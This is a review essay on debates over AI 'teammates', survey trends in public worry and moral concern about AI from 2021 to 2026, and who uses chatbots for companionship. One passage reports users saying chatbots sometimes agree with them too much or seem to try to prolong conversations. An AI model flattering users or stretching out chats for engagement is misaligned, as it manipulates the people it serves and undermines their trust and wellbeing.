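Supporters of the word "teammate" usually define a team by how its members work. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and work towards a particular goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. By this definition the drone is probably a member of the search team, even if the volunteers feel no fellowship with it. Much of the interest was military. The report quotes a US government commission that wanted the national research laboratories to lead a sustained programme on human-AI teaming.

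In *Machines as Teammates* (Seeber et al., 2020), 65 specialists in collaboration proposed 819 research questions about what might happen if machines became teammates. A smaller group organised the questions into a research agenda that covered possible harms as well as benefits. The number of questions shows how interested researchers were in machine teammates, but it isn't evidence that workers wanted them.

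In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) reviews the debate and finds the case for "teammate" persuasive. He thinks a machine will need the same team skills as people to work well with them, because people have worked in teams for roughly 200,000 years and their patterns of teamwork are well established. He also says designers should expect users to see these systems as teammates whatever anyone calls them, since people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines. He bases this partly on Reeves and Nass's experiments. But Heyselaar's failure to repeat the politeness result suggests that such reactions may fade once a machine is familiar.

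Nass himself did not think machines qualified as teammates. In 2007, he and Victoria Groom argued that teammates must share a goal and a mental model of the work, put the group's needs before their own, and welcome depending on each other. They must also know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another. Groom and Nass thought machines fell short mainly because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness. McCarthy cites many researchers who replied that machines could improve on every point. This reply is convincing for conditions that are abilities, such as keeping track of the plan, but less convincing for putting the group's needs first, because a machine can only do that if it has needs of its own.

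Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, objects to the word "teammate" even for very capable machines. He argues that it encourages designers to copy human abilities instead of using what computers do differently. He also thinks it obscures human responsibility. If a bank calls its loan software a member of the team, a customer wrongly refused a loan may struggle to find out which person is accountable. Advait Sarkar takes a similar view, pointing out that nobody talks about collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer.

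Shneiderman prefers what he calls "supertools", which combine a lot of automation with a lot of human control. One of his standard examples is a digital camera, which does a great deal automatically but lets the photographer preview the picture and decide when to take it. According to McCarthy, critics find such examples too simple to settle how people should work with machines on complicated problems where both act at once. They also accuse people who favor tools of confusing a machine that works as a teammate of humans with a human teammate.

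Dogs best illustrate that distinction. People have long hunted with them, and now work with them to find explosives, drugs and missing people. A search dog can follow a scent its handler cannot detect, and nobody tries to improve it by making it more human. Some researchers therefore think human-animal teams are a better model for AI than all-human teams. Johnson and Vera wrote in 2019 that dogs were much more capable teammates than the most sophisticated technology then in use, even though Alexa was better at language.

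The example answers Shneiderman's first objection well, because it shows that a teammate needn't imitate a person. It also suggests that Groom and Nass required too much of a teammate, since a dog can be one though it probably has no beliefs about the value of interdependence. The example only partly answers the worry about responsibility, however. Everyone knows that the handler is responsible for the dog, but there is no equally settled custom for a system that writes fluent reports under its own name, and calling it a teammate might make one harder to establish.

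In practice, both camps want much the same design. Shneiderman asks for machines that are predictable and controllable, which are two of Johnson and Vera's three requirements. The camps differ most clearly over initiative. Shneiderman wants a person to decide whether and when each action happens, whereas a teammate would sometimes act without being asked. Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a side. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes the word "sidekick" for a machine that does work and helps others do it. The "joint activity" school, which McCarthy favours, studies how well the people and machines perform together. A new word might reduce confusion, but it wouldn't settle how much initiative people will accept from a machine.

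### What prospective teammates said

In *An Ideal Human*, Rui Zhang, Nathan McNeese and colleagues (2021) surveyed 213 people and interviewed 20 about working with AI teammates in multiplayer online games. Games were a sensible choice because players had been fighting alongside computer-controlled characters for years, while hardly any office workers had had an AI colleague.

The players had mixed feelings about how AI teammates behaved, but were positive about playing with them in future. They wanted an AI teammate to be good at the game, share their understanding of what was going on, communicate in a sophisticated, human-like way, and behave and perform like a human. They were asking for some of the imitation that Shneiderman warned designers against.

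This is rather different from what people wanted at home, where Völkel and colleagues' participants mostly asked for a capable helper and hardly ever for a friend. One explanation is that people play team games partly for the company, so a silent expert would spoil the fun. Another is that players in a fast match have no time to type instructions and need a partner who understands a hint. An office worker might also need such a partner without wanting the company. A bad teammate in a game also does very little harm, so the players' optimism may not extend to machines that could damage their work or careers.

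In an earlier laboratory study, *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon had 56 people work with a computer. Those who were told that they and the computer depended on each other saw it as more like themselves, found its information friendlier and better, and were more willing to follow it. Giving people a shared team identity with the computer, without the dependence, had no such effect. If this holds for modern systems, just calling a product a "teammate" may do little to change how people feel about it. The result also fits Nass's 2007 argument, since people can feel that they are in a team with something that doesn't meet the conditions for being a teammate.

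### Experiments on "teammates" that were really assistants

Researchers ran many more experiments on human-AI teams in the years around ChatGPT's release, but they used the word "team" for very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) analysed 53 experimental papers. The typical team was one person and one AI, and the most common settings were games, object classification, and aviation, military or space tasks. In one experiment, the team was a person and five drones, and the person showed the drones how to move and corrected their mistakes.

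Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments partly by how the members depended on each other. In the type they call "AI Assistant", the work is sequential: one party completes a step and passes the result to the other. The most common task was classifying objects. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of an agent in real workplaces, reports that nearly half of the experiments in the review were of this type, and that in these the person always started the action and the AI followed commands. Another type consisted of groups of at least three members who had different roles and worked closely together. The two types together accounted for 29 of the 53 papers.

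An assistant that takes orders could count as a team member under the National Academies' definition, provided it has a role and the work is interdependent. But it doesn't negotiate over goals, step in uninvited or have a continuing place in a group, and these were much of what made the idea of a machine teammate attractive or worrying. Hughes and Habli suggest that duration is part of what separates a teammate from a tool, because real teams last longer than one interaction. Many of the experiments, however, brought strangers together for a single session.

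General claims about AI teammates are therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the participants worked with. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI-teaming* that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust, but a classifier that runs only on request and an agent that speaks up in meetings could easily cause these problems for different reasons. Favourable results are just as ambiguous, because participants who enjoyed working with an AI "teammate" may simply have enjoyed having a competent assistant that acted only when asked.

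## How attitudes changed between 2021 and 2026

Americans became much more worried about AI in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer than one in five had used it. The share who have used it has since more than doubled, but overall worry has barely changed. Sympathy for AI fell more slowly. In 2023, people were only slightly less likely than in 2021 to say that a machine with feelings would deserve respect, but by 2026 the drop was clear.

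This evidence comes from surveys that sampled different people each time, so it shows how attitudes changed across the population but not which people changed their minds. Nearly all the questions were about AI in general rather than AI as a friend or colleague, and someone can fear AI's effect on the job market and still enjoy talking to a chatbot.

### Feelings, respect and subservience

Sentience Institute, a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey a year before ChatGPT came out. According to its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), the institute has asked five separate samples of American adults the same 86 questions: 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. Each year's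 results have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a change between two years is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is larger than about 4 points.

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) gave respondents a broad definition of "robots/AIs", covering robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs. It defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering".

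Respondents rated how far "current robots/AIs" had the capacity for "experiencing emotions" and "having feelings", on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). These ratings rose between 2021 and 2023, but by 2026 they had fallen back to their 2021 level. The rise may have been fairly small. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the first two samples and found that the most notable increase was in AI's perceived ability to think analytically.

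The ratings did not keep rising, even though the chatbots of 2026 are much better at conversation than those of 2023. This suggests that fluent conversation does not steadily persuade people that machines have feelings. Perhaps the first good chatbots startled people, who then got used to them and decided that a machine can talk well without feeling anything. One respondent in 2026 called AI products "non-living tools", but the survey can't confirm this explanation.

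In answer to a separate question, the share of people who said that an existing AI was sentient barely changed, from 18% in 2021 to 17% in both 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 45% said no and 38% were not sure, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*.

Sentience Institute also reports that people felt less socially connected to AI by 2026. This finding comes from some of the few questions in the survey that touch on AI as a social partner. Respondents chose the pair of circles that best represents how connected a kind of AI is "to humans". The eleven kinds include human-like companion robots, AI personal assistants and factory robots. Because the questions aren't about respondents' own ties to AI, someone who chats with an AI friend every night could truthfully answer that such machines have little connection to humanity. The decline therefore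 isn't good evidence that people have become less attached to their own chatbots.

Attitudes to how people should treat a sentient AI changed more. In 2021, 75% agreed that "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", compared with 71% in 2023 and 64% in 2026. Support for welfare standards to protect sentient AIs fell from 59% to 51% over the five years. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that 37% now think sentient AIs belong in the "moral circle", down from 48% in 2021, and that 31% support giving them legal rights.

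Most of the fall in respect therefore came after 2023. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 measures between 2021 and 2023 and found statistically significant changes in only nine, and the drop in respect was not one of them. ChatGPT's arrival alone did not change people's moral views about AI much.

These percentages exclude people who chose "no opinion", about 17% in 2021 on questions like the one about respect, so the 75% was closer to 62% of the whole sample. People may also have agreed because "respect" sounds like something a decent person should favour. But that tendency was probably much the same each year, so the fall is more trustworthy than the level. An organisation devoted to widening the moral circle also had no reason to want a fall.

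Over the same years, more people came to see AI as dangerous. Support for "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. Gault reports that the share expecting sentient machines to harm people rose from 69% to 82%, but this overstates the finding, because the survey's questions about harm were only about whether AI "may be harmful" and didn't mention sentience.

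In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues suggested that fear of AI might make people less sympathetic to it. The two trends fit this idea, but comparisons between people support it less well. In 2021, people who were more cautious about developing sentient AI showed about as much moral concern for it as everyone else. In 2024, the researchers also gave the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. These people saw less risk from AI than the main sample did. If fear reduced sympathy, they should have shown more moral concern for AI, but they showed less.

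In 2026, 85% agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans". Most people already agreed in 2021, so this view is not a reaction to chatbots. It does not settle whether people want AI friends and colleagues. Although neither a friend nor a colleague is a servant, many people probably had safety in mind when they agreed. One respondent wrote that AI is "something that is not human to be controlled by humans", and a person could believe that while welcoming a chatbot that disagrees with them.

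### Worry and use

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited (with a margin of error of 1.8 points), up from 37% in November 2021. The 2021 question began with a sentence explaining what AI programs do, but the change in wording can't account for the rise, because almost all of it came between two later surveys, in December 2022 and August 2023.

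The increase came mostly from people who had felt equally concerned and excited, whose share fell from 46% to 36% over those eight months. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%.

The table shows worry about AI alongside use of it. The three American columns come from Pew Research Center. The last column comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The Ipsos figures up to 2025 appear in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the latest is from Ipsos' *The British reserve*. A dash means the series has no figure for that year.

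| Year | Americans who have used ChatGPT | Americans who have heard "a lot" about AI | Americans more concerned than excited | People in all Ipsos countries nervous about AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not yet released | – | 37% | – |
| 2022 | – | 26% | 38% | 39% |
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 52% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 40% | 51% | 50% |
| 2025 | 34% | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| 2026 | 44% | 48% | 52% | 50% |

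Both measures of worry jumped between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off, while use kept growing. Ipsos has changed which countries it surveys, but that is unlikely to have produced a 13-point jump so similar to the American one.

Use of chatbots in general grew too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used one in February 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. The 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and the 2026 survey asked whether they ever do. This change in wording should, if anything, have lowered the 2026 figure. About a quarter of adults now use chatbots daily.

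Many of these users are not very enthusiastic. Only 36% enjoy using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount, 38% enjoy it somewhat, and a quarter enjoy it little or not at all. Most (61%) think chatbots help their productivity, but only 16% think chatbots make them happier.

Although the total has stayed flat since 2023, age groups have moved in opposite directions. Adults under 30 were the least worried age group in 2021. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of them who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

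Even when a question keeps the same wording, some of the change in answers between 2021 and 2026 may come from people judging a different kind of AI, rather than changing their opinion of the same one. Nobody in 2021 could have been thinking of ChatGPT. When Gottfried and colleagues asked in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer, from 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

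### Where the mood differs

The worldwide average covers countries with very different attitudes. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In Britain, 62% said AI products made them nervous and 29% said they were excited by them. In 2025, excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous.

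Ipsos notes that many people feel both nervous and excited about AI. The share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025, even though nervousness also rose. Some of the larger increases in this share were in fairly sceptical countries, including Germany (12 points) and France (10 points). In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2.

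*How People Around the World View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited about AI, while Ipsos finds people worldwide almost evenly split. Much of this difference is probably because Ipsos lets people say they have both feelings, whereas Pew asks which is stronger.

Countries that are hopeful about AI tend to have several other things in common. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* links excitement to economic outlook, and people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore are more likely than Europeans or North Americans to expect AI to improve the job market. In Singapore, 81% of people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States. Workers in India and China are also more likely than those in most Western countries to use AI regularly, though this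 comes from an online survey that probably included too many educated city-dwellers. Because these factors occur together, comparing national averages can't show which of them makes people hopeful.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public is. Stanford HAI compares two 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts, defined as people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. The table gives the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next twenty years.

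| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

These figures don't quite support Stanford HAI's description of personal relationships as one of the few subjects on which experts and the public agree, with both expecting harm. Few people in either group expected a positive effect, but some of the rest may have expected no effect or a mixed one, and experts were three times as likely as the public to be hopeful.

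Experts' more favorable views of AI don't show that other people would like it more if they understood it better. Experts do know more, but they also chose to work on AI, and many earn their living from it. Someone who thought in 2015 that AI would be bad for the world was less likely to be presenting at an AI conference in 2024.

### Which explanations fit

People have attributed the rise in worry to familiarity with AI, fear for jobs, distrust of AI companies, and news about AI in general. The surveys can rule out only some versions of these explanations.

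Personal experience with AI can't have caused most of the jump in concern in 2023, although Gault writes that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points when only 18% had ever used ChatGPT. ChatGPT use could explain the whole rise only if more than three-quarters of those users had become mainly concerned within months and hardly anyone had moved the other way. Some people had used only other chatbots, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

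Familiarity has no consistent relationship with worry in the later data either. Gottfried and colleagues found that higher-income Americans were more likely than lower-income Americans to use chatbots (66% versus 41%) and less likely to expect AI to be bad for society (33% versus 40%). Adults under 30 were also more likely than those aged 65 and over to use chatbots (66% versus 23%), but they were more likely to expect AI to be bad for society (48% versus 35%).

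The AIMS comparison with Prolific is also mixed. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the main sample, and the Prolific group felt less threatened by AI. But when Pauketat and colleagues broke down this difference statistically, they found that frequent exposure to AI was associated with feeling less threatened, while more kinds of experience with it were associated with feeling more threatened. Most of the difference between the samples came from something they hadn't measured.

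It remains possible that using AI reassures some people and alarms about as many others.

The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. General concern about AI hardly changed in those two years, so growing fear for jobs doesn't necessarily make people more worried about AI overall.

Worry about jobs is a better explanation for the rise in concern among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 16. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by only 3 points, and concern fell by 9. ChatGPT use is a poor alternative explanation, because it did not grow noticeably among under-30s in the latest year, when their concern rose by 8 points. But Pew Research Center notes that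 young adults also largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to find, so jobs may not be the only reason.

The data on jobs can't explain the 2023 jump, because this question has no figures from before 2024. In 2021, people already gave job loss as one of the main reasons for their concern. Many people seem to worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 56% of workers thought AI was unlikely to replace their job within five years, the same as the year before.

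Distrust of AI companies is widespread but steady. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the Ipsos countries, the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data was 50% in 2023 and 48% in 2025. Steady distrust might help explain why worry has stayed high, but it can't explain a change in attitudes over the same period.

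Distrust could have contributed to the 2023 jump, but there is no comparable figure from before ChatGPT to check this against. Distrust was common by 2023, when only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies, according to *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary*. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, reports that trust in the AI industry predicts people's views on regulating AI, but the link is between attitudes held at the same time, so it doesn't show that distrust came first.

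Distrust also came to differ by party. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats had similarly low confidence in AI companies. By 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans. Almost identical shares of the two parties used chatbots, so a difference in use probably doesn't explain the gap.

General news about AI best fits the timing of the 2023 jump in worry. Worry rose in many countries at once, when few people had used ChatGPT but many were hearing about it. AIMS respondents also reported more exposure to stories and information about AI in 2023 than in 2021. News can have this kind of effect, at least in the short term. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, a single set of articles on AI's dangers shifted readers' views.

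But the amount of news can't be the whole explanation. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by another 15 points after 2023, and worry did not rise with it. In February 2026, 20% of people who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for society, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. If news caused the jump, it was probably because of what people were hearing then, or because many were thinking seriously about AI for the first time.

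In the first AIMS survey, in 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people's exposure to AI predicted their moral attitudes to it, but owning an AI device did not. The exposure score averaged how often people read or watched things about AI and how often they interacted with AI devices that responded to them. The result therefore doesn't show whether stories and information about AI affect attitudes more than using it does.

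Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers behind AIMS, told Gault that AI had become a personal and political issue instead of science fiction, and mentioned low-quality AI content, data centres and job losses. This is plausible, but none of these surveys can separate the effects of news coverage from the effects of the events it describes. Most people who fear for jobs or distrust AI companies have learned about these issues partly from the news.

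### The few questions about AI as a social partner

Only the AIMS questions about companion robots and assistants, among these surveys' questions on AI as a social partner, have figures from before ChatGPT. The others show what people think now, but not whether AI company has become more or less appealing.

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 American citizens in April 2026, asked about 23 things people might do with AI. More people ruled out conversation for companionship than any other use: 69% would not consider it, 14% would, and another 14% had tried it. Only 50% ruled out getting advice on a personal matter, and 20% ruled out looking up the answer to a question. Asked whether people could ever form a deep emotional bond with an AI companion, 59% answered "definitely not". Respondents came from a panel that anyone can join, so the exact figures may be off, but a majority as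 large as 69% is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. By contrast, in a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, 52% of people across 21 countries were at least somewhat excited about using AI for companionship.

Even so, Americans expect AI companions to become more common. Stanford HAI reports forecasts from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Members of the public predicted that 20% of American adults would use an AI companion daily by 2040, while experts predicted 10% by 2027 and 30% by 2040. These forecasts don't show that people want AI companions, since some of those who expect them to become common may dread it.

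Gottfried and colleagues asked people who use chatbots for any purpose how chatbot use affects their relationships with other people. Among these users, 13% said it helps, 15% said it hurts, and 72% said it does neither.

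## Who uses AI for company, and what they say about it

In April 2026, 69% of Americans told YouGov that they would not consider talking to AI for companionship, and 14% said they had tried it. The next month, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions: A National Survey* (2026) classed 27% of American internet users as "AI companion users". Its broad definition of companionship helps explain the higher figure.

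### What counts as company

YouGov also did the interviewing for Elon University's survey of 4,031 American adults who use the internet. The survey asked those who used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least occasionally whether they had used AI for any of seven purposes in the past six months, and counted anyone who chose at least one as a companion user. The first purpose listed was amusement or entertainment, so using AI only for fun was enough to qualify. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), which announced the results, still described the 27% who qualified as having "significant emotional or social" uses for AI. Lee Rainie, who directs the centre that ran the survey, acknowledges in the report that some of them may just be fooling around.

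The 1,000 people who qualified then answered a much longer questionnaire. Multiplying their answers by 27% gives a rough estimate for all internet users:

| Used AI in the past six months | Elon's companion users | All internet users (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| For entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| For advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| To discuss feelings | 32% | 9% |
| To share thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
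| For companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| To role-play situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| For romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The rows overlap because people could choose several purposes. Since 38% asked for personal advice, at least 10% of internet users have used AI for something on the list besides amusement, and the true figure could be as high as 27%. But 45% of Elon's companion users said that AI was "just a tool" to them, like a search engine or a calculator, which suggests that many of them were not using it for company in any ordinary sense.

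About one internet user in twenty uses AI for companionship when lonely, and about one in forty uses it for romantic chat. The figure for discussing feelings, 9%, is close to what Gottfried and colleagues found three months earlier, when one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support. The rough agreement on similar questions is reassuring because their survey recruited people at random, while Elon's used an online panel.

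The estimate for loneliness probably understates how many people use AI for company, because it includes only respondents who remembered being lonely and were willing to say so. Later in the questionnaire, 38% of the same people agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", which would be about 10% of internet users. YouGov's 14% is higher still, but its question covered anyone who had ever tried AI for companionship, lonely or not. Between 5% and 14% of Americans have therefore used AI for company, depending on the time period and wording of the question.

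### Who the users are

Age makes the most difference. Elon classed 36% of internet users under 30 as companion users, and 38% of those aged 30 to 49, but 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those over 65. People in their thirties and forties were thus at least as likely to be companion users as those under 30, contrary to the popular picture of AI company as something for teenagers and students. Education made little difference.

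Men were somewhat more likely than women to qualify as companion users (30% versus 24%). Elon's full results show that 73% of the men in this group and 58% of the women had used AI for entertainment, while 37% of the women and 28% of the men had used it to discuss their feelings. Men were a little more likely to report romantic chat (11% versus 6%) and companionship when lonely (23% versus 17%), but these gaps are small for a sample of this size. People with household incomes under $50,000 were more likely to have turned to AI when lonely than those with incomes over $100,000 (24% versus 15%).

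Hardly any of them relied mainly on a product built for companionship. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% and Google's Gemini for 27%. Only 8% had used Character.AI in the past six months, and 1% used it more than any other chatbot. More than half (55%) had not customised their chatbot at all, and 19% had named it. These figures show that counting only the customers of companion apps would miss many people who confide in a chatbot. Elon's group includes too many people who only wanted entertainment for us to tell which products people choose for romance.

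### Whether people call it a friend

Elon asked the same 1,000 people about friendship in three ways and got three very different answers.

When respondents were given a choice of descriptions, 17% said that AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidant, and 38% chose the middle answer, that it was mostly a tool but they sometimes had friendly conversations with it. When asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated. When asked whether their interactions with AI were "a kind of friendship", 42% agreed, though only 14% agreed strongly.

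The 31% has become the headline figure, and it is a reasonable middle estimate, equal to about 8% of internet users. But the other answers show that many people do not hold the idea firmly. Some who said yes to "friend" would evidently have chosen "mostly a tool" if that had been an option. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which probably explains some of the 42%. The same tendency may explain why twice as many people agreed that they chat to feel less alone as ticked loneliness on a list.

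In the survey, 59% of respondents said they would rather talk to friends or family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both similarly. The question did not distinguish between topics, though the same person might prefer to ask a chatbot about a rash and talk to a sister about a broken engagement.

If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of respondents said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Some of those 36% probably rarely used AI this way, since 38% of the whole sample disagreed that they used it to talk through personal problems.

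Many people who would still choose their friends over AI think it offers something their friends don't. In the survey, 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, and 39% had told it things they would not tell others. "Most people" is a low standard, because it includes strangers and colleagues. People may also confide in a chatbot because it is outside their social circle, and not only because they feel close to it. One unnamed Elon respondent confided in ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over how often to have sex, a subject the respondent never raised with friends.

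Most (77%) often or sometimes felt better after using AI, while 16% often or sometimes felt worse. About a third (35%) said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% said it sometimes seemed to be trying to prolong the conversation. A majority expected AI to increase loneliness and isolation in society. People can find something helpful in small amounts and still worry about what happens when everyone uses it.

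### What heavy users say

Attachment was much more common among people who used AI every day. Daily users made up 36% of Elon's group, and 46% of them considered AI a friend, compared with 13% of people who used it only a few times a year. Among the daily users, 58% agreed that they would feel a personal loss without AI, but only 15% would rather talk with it than with friends or family. Frequent use may build attachment, and attached people may also use AI more often. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that use can contribute, since people assigned to a warm chatbot ended up more interested in AI companionship.

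Elon also invited people to describe the relationship in their own words. The report publishes a selection by theme, which shows the range of views but not how common each one is. One person would swap their chatbot for a better one "with zero emotional response", and another found the idea of anything personal "abhorrent". By contrast, someone else called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me". Several had very little other company. One lived in isolation because of poor health and relied on AI to meet social needs. Another enjoyed having someone to chat with when bored and added, "I have no friends."

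In many of the warmest descriptions, people praised AI for things that human friends find hard, such as being always available, endlessly patient and without an ego to defend. One person described it as what people would be like if they were happier and less flawed. These users knew the chatbot wasn't human, and some liked it for that reason.

*Digital Companionship*, the study of ChatGPT and Replika users, found much the same in interviews with heavy users of both. These users valued human-like qualities such as emotional responsiveness, and qualities no human has, such as constant availability. Some became deeply attached to the chatbot while denying that it was a person. Some also used the products for things other than their intended purpose, such as confiding in ChatGPT or using Replika to help them write.

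Some of the disclosures to Elon were alarming. One person told a chatbot how depressed they were while putting on a "fake smile" for friends and family. Another used AI to talk about suicidal feelings because it wouldn't judge them or intervene, but said they felt no relationship with it. This second person illustrates why surveys need to measure attachment and reliance separately. Questions about friendship alone would have suggested that AI was just a tool to them, without revealing that they were telling it something they may have told nobody else.

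### Self-description and chat records

In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their chatbot in companion terms, using words such as "friend" or "partner". Even among those who didn't name companionship as their main purpose, 46.8% described it this way. Many of them probably came for entertainment and found that having someone to talk to was part of it.

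Character.AI is an unusual site, though, so the 51.0% can't be generalized to all chatbot users. In the chats that some participants donated, 68.0% of sessions included romantic or intimate role-play, and users sought some emotional or social support in 80.3%.

AI companies' own records, by contrast, seem to show that companionship is a small share of use. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional or personal, including coaching and advice about other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

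The different products explain part of the gap. People go to Character.AI to talk to characters, while many go to Claude to write code, and Claude was the main chatbot for only 3% of Elon's companion users. But even on a single product, a share of messages is not comparable with a share of people, and the two can differ when both are correct. Suppose 100 people each send ChatGPT 100 messages a month. Ten send 20 messages each about their personal lives, and the other 90 send none. In a survey, 10% of users would say they talk to ChatGPT about personal matters. In the company's records, 200 of the 10,000 messages would be personal, or 2%.

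ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even 1.9% of them is nearly 50 million a day.

The records may also miss some people who use AI for company. OpenAI sorted messages by topic, so someone who asks about football tactics every evening because they want company would be counted as talking about sport. Anthropic found that long conversations that began as coaching or counselling sometimes turned into companionship, though the person had not come for that. Someone like this might truthfully tell a pollster that they use AI for advice.

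Both companies' studies also came out several months before Elon's survey, and neither company had much reason to exaggerate a use that attracts so much criticism. The studies suggest that companionship is a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots, but they don't show that few people use AI for companionship.

### Young people

Surveys of young people produce the largest numbers, partly because the young use AI more and partly because of how the surveys ask.

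The broadest study is an online one by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covering more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also describes the 33% as having an AI companion, which sounds like a continuing relationship, but using AI as a companion might mean a single conversation.

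A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people said they had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that most of this group found some friends or relatives harder to open up to than the software. This is not very surprising, because nearly everyone has a relative they would not confide in.

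In the Gallup study, only 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with nearly 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Adults in English-speaking countries are also among the more reluctant about AI, but Italy's figure doesn't fit the idea that Europeans are wary of it. Almost half of the young Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles, and the most common rating in most countries was medium. People in different countries may use rating scales differently. Gallup's researchers also warned that people may expect different things of a chatbot and a human friend, so a "high quality" AI friendship isn't necessarily as good as a human one.

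Almost all of these young people (93%) had at least one strong friendship in person. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the study can't show whether lonely people seek out AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else causes both.

Gallup found that about six in ten young people often or always scrolled through online content when they were lonely, and that those who did found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. For a lonely teenager late at night, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be TikTok. De Freitas and colleagues likewise compared an AI companion with YouTube in their experiment.

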